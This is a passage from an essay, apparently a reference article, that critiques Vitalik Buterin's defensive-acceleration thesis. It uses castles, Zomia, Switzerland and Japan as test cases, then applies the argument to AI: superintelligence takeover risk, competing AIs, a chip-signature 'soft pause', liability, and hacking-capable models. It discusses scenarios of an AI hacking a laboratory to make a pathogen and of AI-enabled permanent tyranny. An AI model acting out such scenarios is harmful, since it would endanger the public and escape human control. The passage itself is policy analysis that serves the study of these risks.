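Scott's account of Zomia is about escape more than fortification. He argues that many hill people descended from people who fled the lowland states' taxes, forced labor and conscription. They lived in small scattered groups, moved their fields, and grew root crops that could stay in the ground until needed. Tax collectors therefore found little to count or seize, even without the walls that barons used to make their wealth harder to assess. Zomia is a better example than the castle of what Buterin wants, because no lord controlled access to the protection.

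In a 2010 review, Victor Lieberman, a historian of Burma, found too little evidence that people had fled the lowlands on the scale Scott describes. He also thought Scott had neglected how the hills' own environment and culture shaped life there. If he is right, mountains still kept states out, but the loose politics of the hills may have had causes other than people fleeing the lowlands.

Some of the hill societies were far from free. In the Liangshan mountains of southwestern China, which fall within Scott's Zomia, the terrain that kept out the Chinese state also protected Nuosu nobles who kept slaves, many of them captured Chinese. The Communist government ended the practice in the 1950s.

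### Islands and open country

The sea does not reliably protect a country from invasion. The English conquered Ireland even though it is an island. England itself suffered repeated successful invasions during the Wars of the Roses, when, according to Desierto and Koyama, an army could land almost anywhere on its coast. The sea protects a country that has the ships to control it, but those ships can also carry an army abroad. Britain, which Buterin cites as a freedom-loving sea power according to 80,000 Hours, ran slave plantations on Caribbean islands for about two centuries.

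Japan is harder to fit into the theory. It repelled Mongol invasions in 1274 and 1281, and no foreign power conquered it before 1945. From the 1630s, however, its military rulers forbade most Japanese to leave and allowed foreign trade only through a few tightly controlled channels, and these restrictions were easier to enforce because the country was surrounded by sea.

Exposure to attack didn't always concentrate power, either. In western Europe, Viking and Magyar raiders struck from several directions, and no king's army could be everywhere. Desierto and Koyama think this is one reason that authority passed to local lords. They contrast it with China, where the main threat came from one direction, the steppe. The European lords resemble the permanent protector Buterin worries about, but they stayed in power partly by building castles, so a defensive technology helped to entrench them.

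Poland is mixed evidence for Buterin's view that decentralized government has the most trouble where defense is hard. The country lay on a broad, open plain, yet its nobles had a limited form of self-government. They elected their kings and sat in a powerful parliament, while holding their peasants as serfs. Poland's end fits Buterin's view, since its neighbors divided the whole country among themselves between 1772 and 1795.

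Buterin's examples can't show that easy defense tends to help freedom, because he chose places with both good natural defenses and politics he admires. But none of the examples here rules out such a tendency. A fair test would list well-defended places without regard to their politics, make a similar list of exposed places, and compare how many on each list were free. Savoy, Japan and Liangshan would belong on the first list, along with Switzerland.

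### Who controls the defense

Buterin has a reasonable reply to much of this, which is that castles don't meet his standards. He asks for defense that is decentralized and democratic as well as strong, and for tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying. A castle was also a base for raids, and the people around it had no say in how its lord used it.

The word "decentralized" is not enough to exclude feudalism, however. Hundreds of private castles were a very decentralized system from the king's point of view, but a villager lived under one castle and one lord. The condition rules out feudalism only if it applies at every level, down to the household, and the exclusion then depends mostly on the word "democratic".

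Control of the defenses seems to explain more about who was free than ease of defense does. Castles and Swiss militias could both make conquest difficult, but castles benefited the barons who owned them, while the militias benefited the citizens who filled their ranks. Ease of defense mattered more for whether a political arrangement could survive. It helped preserve both Swiss self-government and Nuosu slavery, and the Polish nobles lost their republic because it was hard to defend.

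The condition also risks making Buterin's claim circular, because if only democratic defenses count, we should expect to find them in democracies. Self-government may also lead to such defenses rather than result from them, since the Swiss valleys needed some of it before they could raise their militias. For the claim to be about technology, the condition has to depend on features that people can observe in advance, such as what a defense costs and whether a few people can withhold it from everyone else. A basic stone castle cost about as much as a foot archer earned in a hundred years, so villagers were never likely to own one. A farmer could afford a pike, but pikes were as useful for attack as for defense, and the Swiss who carried them also conquered Aargau and Thurgau.

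## Does the argument carry over to AI?

Buterin's argument carries over fairly well to some dangers from AI, such as hacking and engineered disease, but poorly to superintelligence. Good defenses could take decades to build, while superintelligence might be only years away. To gain time, Buterin would consider giving three international bodies the power to stop most of the world's AI hardware, which is hard to reconcile with his distrust of central control.

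### The case against a single controller

Many people who fear superintelligence want one organization to build it, or to stop everyone else from building it. In his 2023 essay, Buterin predicts that a proposed multinational consortium for advanced AI would, if successful, tend to become a minimal world government. Another proposal is the "pivotal act", in which an AI does one thing that makes the world easier to defend and then stops.

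Buterin doubts that people would trust anyone with a monopoly on advanced AI. In November 2023 he ran nine small online polls, asking on three platforms about three possible monopolists: a corporation, a government and a multinational body. In all nine, most respondents said they would rather delay advanced AI by ten years for everyone than give the monopolist a ten-year head start. Delay won by at least two to one in seven of the polls.

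People who answer Buterin's polls are probably not typical of the public. The question also left out who would enforce the delay. Buterin acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that a global pause would probably require something like global government, and that people with other agendas would then try to seize control of it.

Buterin fears a permanent tyranny because AI could remove old limits on rulers. Past despots could not be everywhere or watch everyone. Modern transport has made distance less of an obstacle, and AI could make it easier to watch everyone. He told 80,000 Hours that in Russia the authorities let a protest happen, identify the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and come for them days or months later. Robot armies would remove another limit, because human soldiers can refuse orders.

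Medieval history makes this fear more plausible. Kings bargained with barons who owned castles partly because they needed the barons' soldiers and revenue. A ruler whose machines did the fighting and most of the work would need much less from his subjects, so they would have little to bargain with even if they were well defended.

### Rival AIs and human–machine hybrids

Some opponents of a single controller want many competing AIs that keep each other in check. Buterin doubts that the balance would last. Ethereum's developers needed deliberate, coordinated effort to stop one program from running most of the network, and the leading program's share fell from above 70 percent to under 45. Buterin expects a balance among superintelligent AIs to be harder to maintain, because the strongest could use its lead to improve itself faster.

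Suppose one AI starts 10 percent ahead of another. If both double in capability every year, the lead stays at 10 percent. But suppose an AI's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its capability, so that an AI twice as capable grows twice as fast. By the time the weaker AI's capability has grown tenfold, the stronger one is eleven times as capable as the weaker.

The leaders have not pulled away like this so far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about four months behind the best closed ones. It also finds that the length of task open models can handle is doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. But these figures come from a period when people still directed most AI research, and Buterin worries about what will happen when AIs direct it.

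Buterin thinks that even a stable balance among superintelligent AIs might leave people as their pets. He would rather combine human and machine thinking. This could start with software that lets an artist and an AI take turns improving a picture. Brain-computer interfaces would later cut the time for each exchange from seconds to milliseconds, and people might eventually upload their minds.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, compared this to building an airplane around a bird, where the bird would only slow the airplane down. Buterin replied that flight is much easier to specify than intelligence, and that today's AIs already depend on vast amounts of human writing and video. His reply gives good reason to think people can contribute now, but weaker reason to think they always will. Buterin conceded that competition might eventually squeeze out the human part.

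### If superintelligence comes before the defenses

Buterin found the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that AI might match people generally within three years and reach superintelligence three years after that. Accelerating good technology, such as cleaner air, faster vaccines and secure software, would be adequate preparation if strong AI were fifty years away, but on this shorter timeline governments would also have to slow down dangerous technology.

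In early 2024 Buterin thought AI progress had slowed a little, and he put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at 8 or 9 percent. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) describes a much faster pace, writing that people were dealing with chatbots in 2024 and are proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem, in 2026. He claims only medium confidence about what comes next, but the objection is harder to dismiss than when he answered it in January 2025.

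Buterin's first answer was liability, which would let people sue over harm caused by AI. He thinks most regulation is too closely tailored to present conditions. A 2024 California bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and then the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for $6 million. Liability doesn't depend on such a threshold. He would like to put it mainly on users, since they decide what to do with an AI. But many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider the companies that build models or offer them as a service. He suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and then uses to do catastrophic harm, which would give a laboratory, for example, a strong reason to secure its computers.

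Liability gives companies little reason to prevent a disaster so large that nobody could collect damages afterward. It also does little to restrain militaries, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

### The soft pause

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. One way would be to fit industrial AI hardware, but not consumer hardware, with a chip that lets it run only if it receives three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation. The signatures would work on every device or on none, so the bodies could not keep one company's machines running while they stopped everyone else's.

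He calls this a stopgap, because a laptop can probably do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. But he has kept to the idea. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to AI data centers, Buterin answered that the ability to cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent would be better (Basu, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*).

The soft pause is a large departure from decentralization. Private owners would keep their hardware, but any one of the three signing bodies could shut all of it down by withholding its signature, or threaten to do so to get its way in an unrelated dispute. Requiring only two signatures would weaken that threat, but two bodies could then keep the machines running even if the third saw danger.

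Under a similar arrangement, medieval French overlords could demand entry to a vassal's castle in an emergency, and an overlord could demand it of one lord while sparing his friends. Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures are designed to prevent such favoritism, and in that respect his plan is better than most schemes for central control. But a government that made its own chips could leave out the lock, and governments able to do that tend to have powerful armies. Buterin relies on random inspections to catch them, so inspectors would need access to places that armies normally keep secret. His warning about protectors who stay in power permanently also applies to whoever runs the pause.

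### Can one strong defense make up for a weak one?

A pause would help only if people used it to build defenses in the fields that matter. Buterin, citing cannon and castles, told 80,000 Hours that strong defenses in one field can make up for weak ones in another. If so, people need not succeed in every field. But secure computers do not stop a pathogen, and his example is doubtful too, because physical warfare clearly favors attackers today if it includes nuclear weapons.

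A strong defense can compensate for a weak one when an attack has to get through both. Suppose an AI must hack a laboratory and then use it to make a pathogen, with a 10 percent chance of success at the first step and 50 percent at the second. Its chance of succeeding at both is 5 percent. If hacking and disease are instead independent ways to cause a catastrophe, with the same odds, the chance that at least one works is 55 percent. Buterin has the first kind of case in mind when he says that fixing cybersecurity would rule out the doom scenarios in which an AI hacks things. Fixing cybersecurity would not stop a person with legitimate access to a laboratory from making the pathogen.

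Castles could compensate for weakness in open battle because they gave the defender some choice about where to fight. A lord who expected to lose a battle could often stay behind his walls. But someone planning a catastrophe with AI can look for whichever domain has the worst defenses.

The history of cannon is mostly about defense recovering within one field, siege warfare. Attackers had the advantage for about ninety years, until engineers developed artillery fortresses, which only wealthy states and cities could afford. Europe survived that period, but people might not survive even a short one in which AI made a worldwide plague easy to start. Buterin recognizes this difficulty. He told 80,000 Hours that technology may end up reasonably good for defense, but that nobody knows how much room for error there is on the way.

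### What happens as both sides spend more

The political scientists Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe offered a way to think about that transition in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They modeled how an attacker's chance of success depends on each side's spending and how it changes as both spend more. In their simple models of ground invasions and software attacks, extra spending favors the attacker at first and the defender later.

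An example with invented numbers shows why this could happen with software. A program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender have the same independent chance of finding each one. The defender fixes every flaw he finds, and the attacker gets in if he finds any that the defender missed. If the chance of finding each flaw is 1 percent, the attacker gets in about 9 percent of the time. At 50 percent, he gets in about 94 percent of the time. At 99 percent, his chance falls back to about 9 percent, because the defender has fixed nearly everything.

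Buterin's hope for computer security corresponds to the far end of this model. He told 80,000 Hours that if everyone had a perfect bug-finding AI, developers would run it before releasing their code, and attackers would have nothing to exploit. The model also suggests that security could get much worse before reaching that point.

The simple model leaves out the work and risk defenders face in fixing a flaw after it is found. Organizations have to test and install each repair, and a rushed update can itself cause failures. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers around the world.

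The long-run outlook for defense may be less favorable in biology than in software. Wiblin pointed out that people cannot rewrite human bodies, as they can a faulty program, whenever someone discovers a weakness. Buterin proposes protecting the body from outside with measures such as air filtering, which work against many diseases at once. These measures don't require a new discovery about each pathogen, but people have to install them in a great many buildings.

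### Is there one balance to shift?

Effective altruists have also questioned the language of offense and defense. According to a 2026 critique from the blog The Course Correct, republished on their main online forum, there is no single offense–defense balance, because the ratio depends on who is fighting, over what and where. A country might be cheap to defend against an enemy who wants half its territory but not against one who wants all of it.

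Rivals may also be unsure who will attack. The Course Correct imagines an exposed country that must spend three times as much to attack its mountainous neighbor as the neighbor spends on defense, a ratio of 3. The neighbor can attack for one-sixth of what the exposed country must spend to defend itself, a ratio of 1/6. The Course Correct multiplies the two ratios to get 1/2 and concludes that both countries have reason to attack. That conclusion is too strong, because dividing each country's cost of attack by its own cost of defense and multiplying the results gives the same product. A product below 1 therefore means that attack costs less than defense for at least one country, but not necessarily for both.

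In a more damaging example, which does not depend on the arithmetic, the exposed country builds a wall to keep its neighbors out. One neighbor has biological weapons but has never used them for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The wall reduces that danger, which makes an attack more attractive. Missile defenses raise a similar problem, since a state that feels safe from retaliation has less reason to hold back. Castle lords also raided their neighbors more freely because they had somewhere safe to return to.

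The Course Correct still favors some defensive technology, but argues that peace depends more on diplomacy and alliances. That is persuasive for conflicts between states, but it matters less for a lone terrorist with a pathogen, where everyone else is plainly the defender. The open designs Buterin emphasizes also help with the problem of the wall. A country might feel freer to release a disease if it alone had excellent air filters, but it would gain little from doing so if its targets had them too.

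### Defensive or decentralized?

Buterin wants technology that is both defensive and decentralized. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) treats these as separate axes, one from offense to defense and the other from tools for big groups to tools for small ones. AI companies in 2026 often had to choose between defense and decentralization.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, chose decentralization and made the weights (trained parameters) of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro public in November. To limit misuse, it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which weakened the model's hacking skills but did not eliminate them. Defenders can use those skills to check their own systems without asking anyone's permission, but attackers can use them too, and Moonshot cannot take the weights back. Restoring a forbidden ability to an open model takes extra training, which Buterin calls only a "speed-bump".

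By March 2026, Anthropic had found that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation-state, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026). Anthropic chose defense, and in April it announced Project Glasswing to try to head off a cybersecurity crisis. It kept a similar policy in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The two are the same underlying model, but Fable is generally available with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use Mythos.

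Restricted access gives defenders a head start, but a private company decides who counts as a defender, much as a lord decided who could shelter in his castle. The head start may also last only about four months, if open models trail closed ones in hacking by as much as Mozilla finds they do in general ability. Large companies might be able to fix the vulnerabilities the restricted model can find in that time, but a small hospital running old software probably would not.

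Cryptography, which underlies secret codes and digital signatures, has been the best example of a defense with both of Buterin's qualities. Anyone can use it for almost nothing, and breaking it has been enormously expensive. But it may be losing some of that advantage. In October Buterin warned that AI could weaken it (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). By December the US government and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to "post-quantum" cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*).

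Cannon forced castle owners to give up or build defenses they couldn't afford. Users of cryptography are better off if the new methods prove secure, because software costs little to copy. But they still depend on their banks, and on the companies that maintain their phones and browsers, to switch in time.

### Who has taken up defensive acceleration?

Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found startups, was an early adopter of defensive acceleration. In 2024 it launched a program for defensive technology that paid founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000, according to 80,000 Hours. It called the program "def/acc", narrowing the several meanings of Buterin's "d" to defense.

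Large AI companies have also adopted some of the language. The Course Correct quotes OpenAI saying its Rosalind Biodefense project is meant to "advance defensive acceleration in biology". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, has written that attackers have an advantage in biology but that future technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense. Neither statement includes a commitment to spread power. In 2023, Buterin cited OpenAI's board as an example of a small group with too much power.

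Buterin recognized early the danger that people would relabel their existing work. He told 80,000 Hours that when he recommends something to Ethereum developers, they often describe what they were already doing as part of his vision and change their behavior by perhaps 10 percent.

In 2026, Buterin argued with people on both sides of his position. In April he debated Guillaume Verdon, a founder of e/acc, about whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). In his November essay, he answered Scott Alexander, a blogger he has admired since his teens. Alexander had defended what he calls Plan C, in which the more responsible AI companies race ahead, use their lead to make dangerous AI safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Plan C is not Alexander's first choice, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA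 Seems Deeply Confused*, notes that Alexander still supports a global pause.

Buterin thinks Plan C is equivalent to openly trying to dominate the world, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys" and must get there first. His alternative combines access to open models, widely distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). These measures could conflict. Wider access to the best open models would make it harder for a few companies to control AI, but could also shorten the few months defenders now have to repair their systems before attackers get the same tools.
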